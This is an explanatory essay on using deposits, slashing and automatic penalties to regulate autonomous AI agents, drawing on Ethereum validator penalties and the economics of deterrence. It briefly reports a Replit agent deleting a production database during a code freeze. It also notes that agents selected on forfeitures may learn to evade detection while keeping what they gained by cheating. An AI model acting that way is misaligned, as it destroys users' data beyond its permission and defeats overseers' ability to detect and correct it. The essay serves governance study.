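# Deposits, Slashing and Automatic Penalties as Ways to Regulate Autonomous Agents

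## How a deposit or an automatic penalty can bind an agent

A deposit, also called a bond or a stake, is money or tokens that someone locks up in advance and loses if they break a stated rule. Bail in American courts is an older example, which *The Bail System* analyses in economic terms. A defendant pledges assets, or has a professional bondsman pledge them, and forfeits them by failing to appear for trial. Blockchains made the forfeiture automatic. A smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds funds and moves them once set conditions are met, can take a deposit without a judge's order or the loser's cooperation. Ethereum and similar networks have for some years confiscated deposits this way from validators, the computers that propose and confirm blocks. This is usually called slashing. Since 2025 researchers have proposed the same treatment for autonomous AI agents, which are programs,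 mostly built on language models, that carry out tasks, spend money and operate other software with little supervision.

### One job, from deposit to payout

Suppose a company lets an outside operator's agent tidy up a database by deleting rows in one named part of it, and the agent deletes too many. A worse case occurred in July 2025, when an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a production database during a code freeze. *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) cites that incident and describes a protocol, Recourse, for settling milder cases like the first.

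Before the agent acts, the operator registers a contract on a blockchain. The contract specifies the permitted action, the part of the database it may affect, and how to undo a mistake (restore a snapshot). It also specifies which losses count, what evidence will prove them, and a formula that converts lost rows and downtime into dollars, up to $1,000. The operator then locks $10,000 in a vault, another smart contract that neither the operator nor the customer can open alone.

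The agent runs and deletes too much. An adapter, the piece of software between the agent and the database, signs a receipt recording the state before and after. The operator's software then restores what it can and signs a second receipt recording what was and was not restored. After that, a claimant can post a bond and claim for the remaining loss. This opens a challenge period in which any counterparty may post a bond and dispute the claim. If nobody does, the vault pays the customer the amount set by the formula. If someone disputes the claim or the evidence is weak, the case goes to arbitrators, who can award no more than the cap. If the job had gone well, there would have been no claim and the operator would have got its money back. The scheme does not cover stolen data or irreversible transfers, because nobody can set an upper limit on those losses in advance.

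The operator has $10,000 locked but can lose at most $1,000 over one mistake. The rest is held to cover other claims that might arrive at the same time. In simulated bursts of failures, the pool fully covered eight simultaneous failures but not sixteen. The operator's incentive to take care over a single job should therefore come from the $1,000 at risk, and a customer who judges that incentive by the full deposit will overestimate it.

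Recourse is a prototype, deployed on a public test network with a stand-in for the arbitrators. In tests on synthetic failures, it cut uncompensated harm by about half (49.8 per cent, plus or minus 12.6 points) compared with a baseline of permission checks and local recovery. An ordinary escrow service with the same payout rule achieved the same reduction. The blockchain's only added benefit is that the operator cannot refuse to pay and no single platform can block a dispute or lose the record.

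### The parts of a scheme

*Automated Penalty Institutions on Staked Blockchain Networks* (Alston, Bugge and Lehr, 2025) surveys the penalties on the largest such networks and divides a penalty policy into the actions that trigger a penalty, the penalty itself and the means of assessing it. A finer division helps for AI agents, because schemes tend to fail where one part connects to the next.

| Part | In the database job | What happens if it is weak |
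|---|---|---|
| Identity | The operator's registered contract and address | Nobody can match the offender to a deposit |
| Deposit | $10,000 in the vault | There is too little to take |
| Rule | Delete only within a named area; pay for losses by formula | The parties disagree about what the operator promised |
| Trigger | A claim for rows still missing after recovery | The penalty falls on the wrong conduct |
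| Evidence | Signed receipts | The operator writes its own alibi |
| Adjudicator | The challenge period, then arbitrators | False claims succeed or true ones fail |
| Penalty | The remaining loss, up to $1,000 | Paying is cheaper than behaving |
| Delay before withdrawal | Funds stay locked while claims are open | The operator empties the vault before anyone notices |

It is easy to confuse a rule with its trigger. The rule is what the parties care about, such as not wrecking the database, while the trigger is something a program or a panel can observe. False triggers and missed offences occur when the two don't match. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) bluntly states the limits of using blockchain to close this gap: "Blockchain does not make agents trustworthy." A smart contract can enforce a spending limit or an escrow condition because the relevant facts are already on the blockchain, but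 somebody has to report a missing database row.

Bindschaedler and colleagues grade each receipt by who signed it. A receipt from the database provider, or one that anybody can replay from public data, may settle a claim quickly. A receipt signed only with the operator's own key goes to arbitration. All the receipts in their sandbox tests were of this weaker kind.

Letting claims settle unless someone disputes them also requires someone to check them. Let *b* be the claimant's bond, γ*b* the challenger's, and *c* the cost of inspecting a claim. A challenger who thinks the claim false with probability *s* expects *sb* − (1 − *s*)γ*b* − *c* from disputing it, so a dispute is profitable only when *s* exceeds (γ + *c*/*b*)/(1 + γ). With equal bonds and negligible inspection costs, this threshold is one half. If inspection costs a fifth of the bond, it rises to 0.6, and on small claims it may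 be too high for any challenger to meet. In the Recourse simulation, inflated claims with no challenger present raised losses about fivefold, from 3,782 units to 18,853.

A penalty rule is harder to write for an AI agent than for a validator, whose duties a protocol can list. People hire agents to use judgement in situations nobody foresaw. Alston and colleagues point out that in such work people often can't tell afterwards whether an unexpected act broke the rules or was a proper use of discretion. An automatic penalty will therefore punish some good decisions or excuse some bad ones, depending on how strict its trigger is.

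Penalties also differ in what they take. Forfeiture takes something the agent has already handed over. A fine on earnings needs no capital in advance, but it works only if the agent is owed money and stays to collect it. Suspension costs the agent its profit for the idle period, and exclusion costs it all future profit, so both hurt a highly profitable agent most and hardly affect one that was about to leave. Most proposals combine these penalties. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) suggests holding an agent's reward in escrow and, after a violation, taking the reward plus a penalty proportional to the violation's severity. It also suggests the possibility of bonds in computing time instead of money. Under *AI-Governed Agent Architecture for Web-Trustworthy Tokenization of Alternative Assets* (2025), an agent that fails its duties loses part of its stake, and one that has lost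 its whole stake may have to stake again, and possibly be vetted again, before it returns.

### When honesty pays

How large does the deposit have to be? Write *g* for what the agent gains by cheating and *D* for the deposit. A cheating agent forfeits with probability *p*, so it expects *g* − *pD*. An honest agent gains nothing extra and still forfeits with some smaller probability *q*, through false triggers, so it expects −*qD*. The ordinary profit on the job and the cost of locking up the deposit are the same in both cases and cancel out. Honesty does at least as well when −*qD* ≥ *g* − *pD*, which is to say when

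(*p* − *q*)*D* ≥ *g*.

The same condition covers carelessness, if *g* is the cost of a precaution that the operator skips.

The table assumes a gain of 100 and gives the smallest sufficient deposit for several detectors. A detector is whatever looks for signs of a fault. The table also gives an honest agent's expected loss from mistaken penalties and its cost of tying up the deposit for a month per job, at an illustrative rate of 1 per cent a month.

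| *p* (cheat forfeits) | *q* (honest agent forfeits) | Deposit needed | Honest agent's expected forfeiture | Cost of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 204 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 2,500 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 0.001 | 2,041 | 2 | 20 |

If detection is ten times worse, the deposit must be about twelve times larger, and honest agents bear the cost. In the third row, where the detector is barely more likely to catch a cheat than to accuse an honest agent, an honest agent expects to lose as much through mistaken penalties as a cheat would gain by cheating. If the detector flags both equally often (*p* = *q*), no deposit can deter cheating.

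At the smallest sufficient deposit, the honest agent's expected forfeiture equals *g*/(*p*/*q* − 1). For a given *g*, this depends only on the ratio of true to false triggers, so cutting false triggers tenfold protects honest agents as much as raising detection tenfold does. In the last row, cutting false triggers brings the expected forfeiture back to 2, but detection is still rare, so the deposit is still above 2,000 and the capital still costs 20.

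Agents can also decline to take part, so a scheme with a poor detector can drive away honest agents and keep the cheats. Suppose a job brings 40 in ordinary profit and the scheme uses the detector in the second row with a deposit of 2,200, slightly less than the condition requires. An honest agent expects to lose 22 to false triggers and pays 22 for its capital, so it loses 4 per job on average. A cheat collects 140, expects to forfeit 110 and pays the same 22, so it gains 8 on average. A much smaller deposit would also fail to deter cheating, but it can be better than this one because honest agents would still make a profit and stay.

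The economics of punishment began with nearly the opposite advice. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968) assumed that people offend when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time. If offenders care only about the average outcome, deterrence depends only on the probability of conviction multiplied by the fine. Police and courts cost money, whereas a fine only transfers it, so society does best by letting the probability fall towards zero and raising the fine to match. But Becker did not think real offenders were indifferent to risk. Estimates for major American felonies suggested that the chance of conviction deterred more than the severity of the sentence. In his framework, this means that offenders like risk, and the argument for near-zero detection then fails.

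The argument fails sooner for deposits, for reasons unrelated to taste for risk. In Becker's basic model, only offenders pay. With a fixed rate of false triggers, the product has to rise as detection worsens, from 102 in the first row of the table to 125 in the second. A fine costs nothing until someone offends, while a deposit costs its owner something every day. A deposit also limits the penalty because, as Alston and colleagues observe, a stake cannot fall below zero. In the Recourse simulation, enlarging the deposit reduced uncompensated harm only until the deposit reached the payout cap. Beyond that point, the share of the money in use fell from 67 per cent to 3 per cent at the top of the range.

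### Bonds, hostages and people who cannot pay

Whoever runs the detector and hears the disputes can be bribed. Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement Malfeasance And The Compensation Of Enforcers*, considered an official who can accept a bribe and faces some chance of discovery. They proposed paying him more than he could earn elsewhere, so that he has something to lose if dismissed, and recovering the excess through an entrance fee when he takes the job. The fee is effectively a deposit, because he earns it back by staying honest and loses the balance if his employer dismisses him. A scheme for agents may need the same arrangement for its adjudicators. In Recourse's simulations of colluding challengers, the rate of wrongly rejected claims reached 58 per cent.

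It also matters who receives the forfeited money, because the recipient may have a reason to invent a breach. Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, studied how firms use hostages to support exchange, mainly where one side has made an investment that it cannot easily reverse or put to other uses. In the literature on such contracts, a hostage differs from ordinary collateral in being valuable to the giver but of little use to the taker, so the taker has little reason to invent a breach. Recourse pays the injured customer, which gives him a motive to exaggerate, and this is why it uses bonds and challenges. *AgentCity* (2026), a design for an economy of agents, splits a slashed stake equally between a treasury and an insurance pool. This weakens the accuser's motive to exaggerate but gives a similar motive to whoever controls the treasury.

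In *The Hostage Problem*, Friedman describes how King Stephen of England took John Marshal's second son, William, as security for the surrender of a castle. John used the truce to bring in supplies and troops. When Stephen threatened to kill the boy, John replied that he had another son and could father more, and Stephen could not bring himself to carry out the threat. Stephen had overestimated how much John valued the hostage, and had relied on a punishment he was unwilling to inflict. A smart contract solves the second problem because it takes the deposit automatically. But a deposit is still weak security if its owner places little value on it, for example because it is in a token that they got for nothing or expect to collapse.

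Courts alone are not enough, partly because some wrongdoers are judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay what a court would award. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that such injurers take too little care because they cannot lose more than they have. An injurer with $30,000, for example, treats a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000. Suppose a precaution costs $500 and lowers the chance of a $100,000 accident from 2 per cent to 1. It reduces expected harm by $1,000 but saves the injurer only $300, so he does not take it. In Shavell's model, injurers with little enough wealth take no care at all. They also take up activities they should avoid, as when an electricity company, in his example, builds a nuclear plant capable of billions in damage because it has only a hundred million to lose. Such parties are also reluctant to insure. In the $30,000 case, seven-tenths of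 the premium for full cover would pay for losses the injurer would never have borne.

The problem is milder under a negligence rule, because an injurer who took proper care is not liable at all. Automatic schemes can rarely use such a rule, because someone would have to judge how careful the operator had been, and a program that reads receipts can only count missing rows.

A deposit makes money available to collect, but if it is smaller than the possible harm, it does not change Shavell's arithmetic. An operator with $30,000 locked in a vault and nothing else to lose still skips the precaution. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish injurers who cannot pay from defendants who cannot be caught, two groups that earlier writers had treated as one. A deposit helps with defendants who disappear, because the money stays behind. It helps with those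 who cannot pay only if the rules require them to put up more than they would otherwise have put at risk. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that such requirements may improve decisions about whether to engage in a risky activity and how much care to take, but may also exclude parties with few assets whose activity was worthwhile.

### Agents that come back under another name

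Many software agents can routinely disappear before anyone holds them liable. On an open blockchain, an agent acts from an address that may not be traceable to any person, and a new address costs almost nothing. Exclusion and a bad reputation therefore do little to deter an agent that can return the next day under a different address.

Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model the choice such an agent faces. In each period it can either work honestly for a fee or steal part of what customers have entrusted to it and start again from a worse position. Because reputation brings in business, an agent with a better reputation loses more by stealing, but it also has more within reach to steal. If it can rebuild its reputation quickly under a new identity, it may lose less than it gains from the theft.

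An advance deposit changes this because the money is already held when the agent disappears, and its next identity has to post a new deposit. In the model, the stake is a fraction κ of the funds the agent handles. Let θ be the fraction it can steal, *f* its fee, and *a* the cost of tying up each unit of stake for a period. Leaving aside the cost of re-entry and of doing the work well, theft beats one period of honest work whenever θ − *f* > κ(1 − *a*). The factor (1 − *a*) appears because Gatta and colleagues charge the cost of capital only to agents that stay honest, so it no longer cancels. If an agent could take 30 per cent of the funds, earns a 2 per cent fee and pays 1 per cent for capital, the stake has to be about 28 per cent of the funds it handles, and holding that stake costs a seventh of the fee.

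That comparison ignores the future value of a good reputation. An agent that has a reputation worth keeping needs a smaller stake. But the model assumes that slashing always follows a theft and never happens without one, which is the most favourable case for a deposit. If half of all thefts went unpunished, the stake in this example would have to be about twice as large.

### Whose behaviour the penalty changes

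All of this assumes a party that weighs the gain from cheating against the expected loss, but with an AI agent it is not obvious who that party is.

The most obvious party to bind is the deployer, the person or firm that runs the agent and usually supplies the deposit. The penalties in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) target human owners and include slashing, a damaged reputation and permanent loss of the right to deploy new agents. A deployer with money at stake can narrow an agent's permissions, test it longer, or choose a better model, and none of this requires the agent to understand what a deposit is. If the deployer did not want the fault, the penalty punishes carelessness, and the relevant *g* is what the deployer saves by not checking.

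A penalty might instead influence the agent's own choice in the middle of a task. For that to happen, the agent has to know about the deposit, connect the act it is considering with the loss, and treat the loss as a reason to stop. The last step isn't guaranteed, because the money belongs to someone else and how a language model responds to losing it depends on its training and instructions. Researchers have begun to test whether such models respond to fines in simulated markets. The effect of sanctions that involve no money is even less clear. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that other agents limit their dealings with an offender in proportion to its breach and restore them after it makes amends, as a band of hunters did when it shunned one of its members. The paper says it is unknown whether disapproval from other agents changes an AI agent's later conduct. In its design, the legal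 consequences fall on the person behind the agent either way.

Penalties can also act on the process that produces agents. A developer may train a model on its earnings net of forfeitures, or a deployer may run several agents and keep those that lose the least. Over time this could yield better-behaved agents even if none of them ever considers a deposit. But training and selection of this kind respond to forfeitures, which don't always match faults. An agent that has learned to avoid detection scores as well as one that behaves, and it also keeps what it gained by cheating. Rare detection also weakens the signal. With *p* at 0.05, an agent that cheats on every one of twenty jobs has better than a one-in-three chance of never losing its deposit, and a deployer who judges by results will then conclude that it is the best agent.

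## Proof-of-stake networks: penalties for validators who sign conflicting messages

A deposit deters best when the system catches most cheats and rarely accuses the innocent. Proof-of-stake networks come close to this when a validator signs two contradictory messages. The messages themselves prove the fault, so nobody has to produce a receipt or persuade an arbitrator.

To join a proof-of-stake network, someone locks up coins and runs a validator. Validators take turns proposing the next block of transactions and vote on one another's proposals, and a validator's influence grows with its deposit. Ethereum, the largest of these networks, requires a deposit of at least 32 ether (ETH), its own currency. Bitcoin requires no deposit, but its miners must pay for electricity before they can earn anything, and Alston and colleagues argue that this upfront cost keeps them honest. A proof-of-stake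 vote costs almost nothing. If the chain splits into two branches, a validator that faces no penalty can vote for both and collect a reward whichever one survives. A thief could then pay an exchange on one branch, withdraw dollars, and help the other branch, where the payment never happened, to win.

Each validator signs its votes with a secret key, and anyone can check a signature against the matching public key. Two contradictory votes with valid signatures from one key are therefore enough to prove that the key signed both, regardless of who found them or how long ago they were signed. But the signatures don't show whether the owner, a thief or a misconfigured backup machine used the key, or why.

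### Two rules and a theorem

*Casper the Friendly Finality Gadget* (Buterin and Griffith, 2017) sets out the two voting rules that Ethereum's penalties are based on. Validators in Casper vote only on checkpoints, which in the original design are every hundredth block. The starting block is the checkpoint at height 0, block 100 is at height 1, and so on. Each vote names a source checkpoint *s*, a later target checkpoint *t* on the same branch, and their heights *h*(*s*) and *h*(*t*).

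When validators with at least two thirds of all deposits vote for the same source and target, their votes form a supermajority link between the two checkpoints. The chain's first checkpoint counts as justified, and so does any checkpoint that a supermajority link reaches from a justified one. A justified checkpoint becomes final when a supermajority link runs from it to its direct child. Users can then treat the history up to that checkpoint as settled.

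A validator must never publish two different votes, *s*₁ → *t*₁ and *s*₂ → *t*₂, such that either

1. *h*(*t*₁) = *h*(*t*₂), meaning that both votes have the same target height, or
2. *h*(*s*₁) < *h*(*s*₂) < *h*(*t*₂) < *h*(*t*₁), meaning that one vote lies inside the span of the other.

For example, a vote from height 4 to height 7 and another from 5 to 6 break the second rule. An earlier version of Casper had four rules, some of which required knowing which checkpoints were already justified. Buterin and Griffith dropped those rules so that a violation would not depend on the state of the chain.

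The accountable safety theorem is that two conflicting checkpoints cannot both become final unless validators with at least one third of the deposits broke a rule. Two checkpoints conflict if they lie on different branches, so that neither is an ancestor of the other.

The proof relies on overlapping majorities. If two groups each hold at least two thirds of the deposits, their shares add up to at least four thirds, so at least one third of the deposits must belong to both groups. Among 99 equal validators, for example, any two groups of 66 share at least 33 members. If two supermajority links are incompatible under the rules, validators with at least a third of the deposits must therefore have signed both.

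Suppose two conflicting checkpoints, A and B, are both final, with A at height 5 and B at height 5 or higher. Since A is final, a supermajority link runs from A to its child A′ at height 6.

If B is also at height 5, one supermajority voted for A as a target and another voted for B. The validators in both supermajorities voted for two different targets at the same height, which broke the first rule.

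If B is higher, a chain of supermajority links leads from the starting checkpoint up to B. This chain cannot pass through A or A′, because A would then be an ancestor of B and the two would not conflict. If the chain stops at another checkpoint at height 5 or 6, two different targets at that height each have a supermajority, and the validators in the overlap have again broken the first rule. Otherwise, one link in the chain must skip both heights, starting at height 4 or lower and ending at height 7 or higher. The link from A to A′ lies inside that span, so the validators in the overlap have broken the second rule. The same argument works if A is at any other height.

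Buterin and Griffith also proved that two thirds of the validators can always make a new checkpoint final without anyone breaking a rule, as long as somebody keeps producing blocks. An honest validator therefore never has to choose between doing its job and keeping its deposit. An AI agent that must both finish a task and stay within a budget has no such guarantee.

The theorem shows that guilty validators can be identified, but it does not guarantee that they will be penalized. A proof of guilt takes effect only once it is in a block, and *Bitcoin Staking* (2024) explains that attackers with more than a third of the stake can keep it out. Buterin and Griffith argued informally that honest validators would regard a long chain without the evidence as an attack and move to another branch. In the worst case, the automatic penalty depends on people agreeing, outside the program, on which branch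 to follow.

Slashing also works only if the deposit is still there to take. Validators who had already withdrawn their deposits could use their old keys to sign a rival history without penalty. Casper's original design therefore locks a deposit for about four months after its owner leaves. Users have to check the chain every month or two and refuse to reverse a checkpoint they have already seen become final.

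### What Ethereum takes, and when

Buterin and Griffith proposed taking a validator's whole deposit for any violation, but Ethereum takes very little from a validator who offends alone. Ethereum kept their two rules and added a third against proposing two different blocks for the same turn. The current penalty amounts are in Ethereum's *Electra* specification, part of the 2025 Pectra upgrade.

A slashing begins when somebody notices two conflicting votes and the validator whose turn it is to propose a block includes them in it. The other validators' software checks the signatures and applies the penalty. The offender immediately loses 1/4,096 of its balance, which is 0.0078 ETH for a 32 ETH validator. The reward for reporting is the same amount, and by default the proposer keeps all of it, so the initial penalty in effect passes from the offender to the proposer. Rated's *Slashing on Ethereum*,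 a guide from a company that tracks validators, says the reward is small because a larger one would encourage spam and false reports. A fabricated report would fail the signature check, though, so it would waste the network's time without costing an honest validator its deposit.

The initial penalty used to be much larger. According to Rated, it was 0.25 ETH at first, then 0.5, then 1, and many descriptions, including that of Alston and colleagues, still give 1 ETH. The Ethereum researchers mike and barnabé (2023) argued for reducing it in *Slashing penalty analysis; EIP-7251*. Developers wanted to let a single validator hold up to 2,048 ETH, so that large operators could merge their many 32 ETH validators into a few. At the old rate of 1/32 of the balance, a merged validator could have lost 64 ETH for one mistake, which would have discouraged operators from merging. mike and barnabé suggested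 a constant penalty or one that grew more slowly than the balance. The upgrade instead kept the penalty proportional to the balance and divided the rate by 128, so the largest possible validator now loses 0.5 ETH at this stage.

Ethereum also removes the offender, which can no longer propose blocks or cast valid votes but cannot withdraw its money for 8,192 epochs (the 6.4-minute intervals between checkpoints), or about 36 days. Meanwhile, it pays the ordinary penalties for missed votes. mike and barnabé put these at about 0.068 ETH for a 32 ETH validator when the network had 24 million ETH at stake. A lone offender therefore now loses almost nine times as much from missed votes as from the initial penalty.

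The heaviest possible charge comes halfway through the wait, on about the eighteenth day. Let *B* be the validator's balance, *T* the total stake on the network, and *S* the combined balance of all validators that Ethereum has slashed in the preceding 36 days. The correlation penalty is

*B* × min(3*S*/*T*, 1).

Ethereum applies its correlation penalty on day 18, so it counts faults from about 18 days before the offence to 18 days after. The validator then faces another 18 days of missed-vote penalties, which do not affect that calculation. Ben Edgington explains the arrangement in *Part 3* of eth2book.info, his annotated specification, and remarks that "treating slashed validators fairly is not a big priority for the protocol."

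With 24 million ETH at stake, a validator with 32 ETH would pay the following.

| Validators slashed in the same period | Correlation penalty on 32 ETH | Share of deposit |
|---|---|---|
| One, with 32 ETH | 0.00013 ETH | 0.0004% |
| Forty, with 32 ETH each | 0.005 ETH | 0.016% |
| 1% of all stake | 0.96 ETH | 3% |
| 10% of all stake | 9.6 ETH | 30% |
| One third of all stake | 32 ETH | 100% |

With a multiplier of 3, offenders lose their entire stake if together they hold one third of all stake, the smallest share that could make two conflicting histories final. Up to that share, their combined loss is 3*S*²/*T*, so it quadruples when the offending stake doubles. Offenders with 10 per cent of all stake would lose 720,000 ETH between them, rising to 8 million ETH at one third.

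### Conspirators and people with the same bug

A sliding scale makes sense because a single validator among hundreds of thousands cannot reverse anything. Its gain from double signing, the *g* of the deterrence condition, is close to zero, so a small penalty is enough to deter it. A coalition is more dangerous, so the correlation penalty rises with its size.

Alston and colleagues point out that Ethereum cannot detect whether a thousand misbehaving validators belong to a thousand conspirators or to one person with a thousand keys. The penalty formula adds up all the offending stake regardless of who owns it, so an attacker gains nothing by splitting a deposit among many names. Most penalties on software agents are vulnerable to this kind of splitting.

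But the formula imposes the same penalty when validators fail together by accident. Suppose a fifth of all validators run the same program and a faulty update makes it sign conflicting votes. Each owner would lose 60 per cent of the deposit, even if the owners had no connection to one another. An operator can reduce this risk by choosing a program that few others use. If only 2 per cent of validators ran the program, the same bug would cost each owner 6 per cent. The penalty therefore gives operators a reason to diversify their software, which helps the network because one bug then disables fewer validators.

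The same problem would be worse with a correlation penalty for AI agents. Many deployers build on the same few language models, so one change to a model could make thousands of unrelated agents misbehave in the same week. If their deployers had no comparable model to switch to, the penalty would punish them for a dependence they could do little about.

Ethereum also penalizes absent validators more heavily when their absence is more dangerous. Missing votes usually costs little, but if the network goes more than four epochs without making a checkpoint final, absent validators start to lose stake at an increasing rate. By mike and barnabé's figures, a 32 ETH validator loses 0.016 ETH if this lasts 128 epochs (about 14 hours) and 1 ETH if it lasts 1,024 (four and a half days). The losses shrink the absent validators' voting weight until those still present hold two thirds of the total. A slashed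 validator counts as absent and loses stake in the same way, because otherwise an operator whose machines had failed might deliberately get itself slashed to escape these losses.

### Forty validators in one afternoon

Few validators are ever slashed. ForkLog's *Since 2020, only 0.04% of Ethereum validators have been slashed* reported 226 cases among about 524,000 validators by early 2023, including 75 that happened together in February 2021. By June 2026, the count on Rated's website had reached 573. If the network averaged half a million validators over those five and a half years, a validator's chance of being slashed was about one in 5,000 per year.

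These cases come in clusters. Rated attributes 108 of them to the exchange Kraken, 99 to the crypto-finance company Bitcoin Suisse and 50 to the infrastructure company Ankr, together 45 per cent of the total. Solo stakers, people who run validators for themselves, accounted for another 227. In the two years to June 2026, solo stakers accounted for 62 of 142 slashings, while operators with more than 5,000 keys accounted for only one.

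Most slashings seem to be accidents. According to Consensys' *Understanding Slashing in Ethereum Staking*, the usual cause is running two machines with the same validator key. Consensys sells staking services, so it has an interest in presenting slashing as a mistake that professionals avoid, but the best-documented recent case fits its description.

On 10 September 2025, Ethereum slashed 40 validators that used SSV Network, a system that divides the work of one validator among several operators. SSV Network's *Post-Mortem* (2025) gives a timeline in UTC. At 11:51, SSV's monitors detected that one validator had been slashed for signing two votes for the same epoch. A second wave began at 13:17. By 13:25, engineers had established that all 39 validators in this wave belonged to one cluster, and at 13:38 they contacted its owner, Ankr. Ankr acknowledged the problem and shut down the affected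 operators at 13:45, 28 minutes after the wave began. Two hours later, it confirmed that its staff had mistakenly started a parallel copy of the validators outside SSV's system during maintenance, using the same keys.

Two machines with the same key can break the first Casper rule even if neither does anything malicious. If they receive blocks in a slightly different order, they can reach different views of the chain and cast conflicting votes, each of which looks correct on its own. Operators are sometimes tempted to keep a second machine running to guard against downtime, but this isn't worth the risk, because an hour offline costs far less than a slashing.

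SSV Network concluded that its own software was not at fault. Although it had an interest in that finding, some evidence supported it. SSV's logs for the single validator recorded only one signature, and Ankr took responsibility for the other 39 validators. EthStaker's community notice, *Mass Slashing Event 10 Sep 2025* (2025), also blamed operator error, but it links to SSV's account and so isn't fully independent. The single validator's second vote was still unexplained when SSV published its account.

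The losses were small. CryptoSlate's *Ethereum slashing wipes funds of 40 validators punished for double-signing* reported that one validator lost 0.3 ETH, about $1,300, and suggested that the total might exceed $52,000. These figures are hard to reconcile with the current rules unless the validators held far more than 32 ETH each. A validator with 32 ETH would lose 0.0078 ETH at once and a total of roughly 0.08 ETH by the end of the waiting period. Forty such validators would lose a little over 3 ETH, or about $14,000 at the same price.

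Whether these were false triggers depends on what the rule is for. Ankr's validators did sign conflicting votes, so the detection was accurate. But the rule exists to stop people from reversing settled payments, and nobody was trying to do that. Even when cryptographic evidence establishes the fault with near certainty, most of the penalties can still fall on people who meant no harm.

### Does rarity mean that slashing deters?

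These numbers are weak evidence that the penalty deters deliberate attacks. Anyone who wants to make a conflicting history final needs at least a third of the stake, which was 8 million ETH in the example above. An owner of that much ether would lose heavily from any attack that destroyed confidence in the currency, even if Ethereum had no slashing, so attacks would probably be rare under a much milder penalty too.

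There is better evidence that slashing discourages carelessness. Alston and colleagues found that companies that run validators for others had built systems to prevent double signing, and that some, such as Everstake, advertised that they had never been penalised on Ethereum. Consensys checks for duplicate keys before it activates a validator. Operators pay for these precautions at least partly because of slashing. But some of the effect must come from customers, who can take their deposits elsewhere after an accident, and a large operator may worry more about its reputation than about losing a few ether.

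The Pectra upgrade cut the initial penalty by a factor of 128. If that penalty had been keeping operators careful, slashings should have become more common. Rated's figures show no sign of a surge. They work out at about 71 slashings a year over the two years to June 2026, compared with about 120 a year before that period. Roughly half of the two-year period came after the upgrade. However, Kraken and Bitcoin Suisse account for nearly half of the earlier cases, and a single mistake by Ankr accounts for more than a quarter of the later ones. With so few separate accidents, the comparison is weak evidence of how much the size of the penalty matters.

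A validator is already a simple automated agent, but its software does not weigh the deposit before each vote. The people who run it do that when they decide where to keep the keys and how to carry out maintenance. Alston and colleagues mention an AI agent that had gathered enough ether to become an Ethereum validator, but they doubt that such an agent cares about a penalty in itself. They think it will simply pursue whatever objective its developers have given it.

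### Five per cent, almost everywhere

A comparison between networks with different penalties might reveal more than a count on one network. Alston and colleagues took the first step by compiling the penalties each network sets. They started with the proof-of-stake networks among the 100 largest by market value and added a few smaller ones with unusual arrangements. For networks built with the Cosmos kit, shared code for launching blockchains, they took the settings from a public website. For the rest, they read developers' documentation and asked developers on Discord and Telegram when it was unclear.

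Most networks set similar penalties for double signing. Of the 75 that take a percentage of the deposit for it, 63 take between 4 and 6 per cent, six take less than 2 per cent, and four take more than 8 per cent. Penalties for downtime are much smaller. Of 79 networks, 65 take at most 0.25 per cent, and only one takes more than 1 per cent. The difference makes sense because double signing could be part of an attack, whereas one absent validator does hardly any damage.

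The penalties are no longer similar when measured in dollars. The figures below give the penalty for a validator with the minimum deposit. Of the networks with such a penalty, 80 per cent impose the amount in the 80 per cent column or less, and the other columns work the same way.

| | 20% of networks | 40% | 60% | 80% | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double signing | $1.04 | $11.36 | $52.25 | $5,428.80 | $375,600 |
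| Downtime | none | $0.01 | $0.08 | $73.65 | $6,180 |
| Withdrawal delay | 2 days | 7 days | 14 days | 21 days | 28 days |

On at least three fifths of the networks, a validator with the minimum deposit would lose at most about $52 for the most serious offence on the list. Validators often hold far more than the minimum, and a percentage penalty grows with the deposit, so a typical validator has more at risk than the table shows. Token prices also change daily. Even so, a 5 per cent penalty is a stronger deterrent on some networks than on others.

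Withdrawal delays affect the penalty because a network can take only what is still locked up. A longer delay makes fast detection less important. Alston and colleagues add that a delay can be too long, because a deposit that validators could never withdraw would be an entry fee they had already lost, and threatening to take it would not deter them. The rules vary among the 54 networks with delays. Aptos works in fixed 14-day periods, so a validator that joins on the first day and immediately asks to leave waits another 13 days. Axie Infinity lets a validator leave at once if it has been staking for three days.

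Cardano, one of the largest proof-of-stake networks, has no automatic penalties for validators. Its developers say the protocol keeps validators honest by other means, and Alston and colleagues interpret such a large departure as a deliberate choice. Cardano's survival suggests that a major network can do without slashing, at least under its particular design. But Cardano differs from Ethereum in so many other ways that comparing the two cannot show what slashing contributes.

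Alston and colleagues consider four explanations for why the others agree so closely. Designers may have fitted the penalty to the job, which is much the same on most networks. They may have varied it more or less at random, to experiment or to stand out, and some apparent variation may come from errors in the survey's patchy sources. They may have copied one another. Or the exact number may matter less than having some rule, much as drivers slow down whether the limit is 20 or 25 miles an hour, so long as they expect the police to enforce it.

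Imitation seems to explain much of why so many networks set the penalty at 5 per cent. The survey found that networks with the same original code tend to have similar penalties, and copying a working setting is easy. If so, the 63 networks represent far fewer than 63 independent judgements that 5 per cent is right. Alston and colleagues could not test whether larger penalties lead to fewer offences, because the public websites that record slashings cover too few networks. Someone who copies the customary 5 per cent into a scheme for AI agents would therefore be using a figure that nobody has shown to be right even for validators.

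### Jail, removal and second thoughts

Most networks also suspend or expel offenders. The survey distinguishes jailing, a temporary removal that usually follows downtime, from permanent removal, which some networks call tombstoning and which usually follows double signing. A removed validator earns nothing, and on many networks it also loses its vote on protocol changes.

Permanent removal applies to a key, and its owner can make another. To start again, the owner has to wait for whatever is left of the old deposit and top it up to the minimum, so the real penalty is the lost time and rewards. Investigators could in principle trace the coins to the new validator, but Alston and colleagues regard this as impractical to automate, because exchanges and mixing services (which pool many users' coins to obscure their origin) break the trail. Temporary suspension, or jail, can therefore be as harsh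 as permanent removal if it lasts as long as starting again would take.

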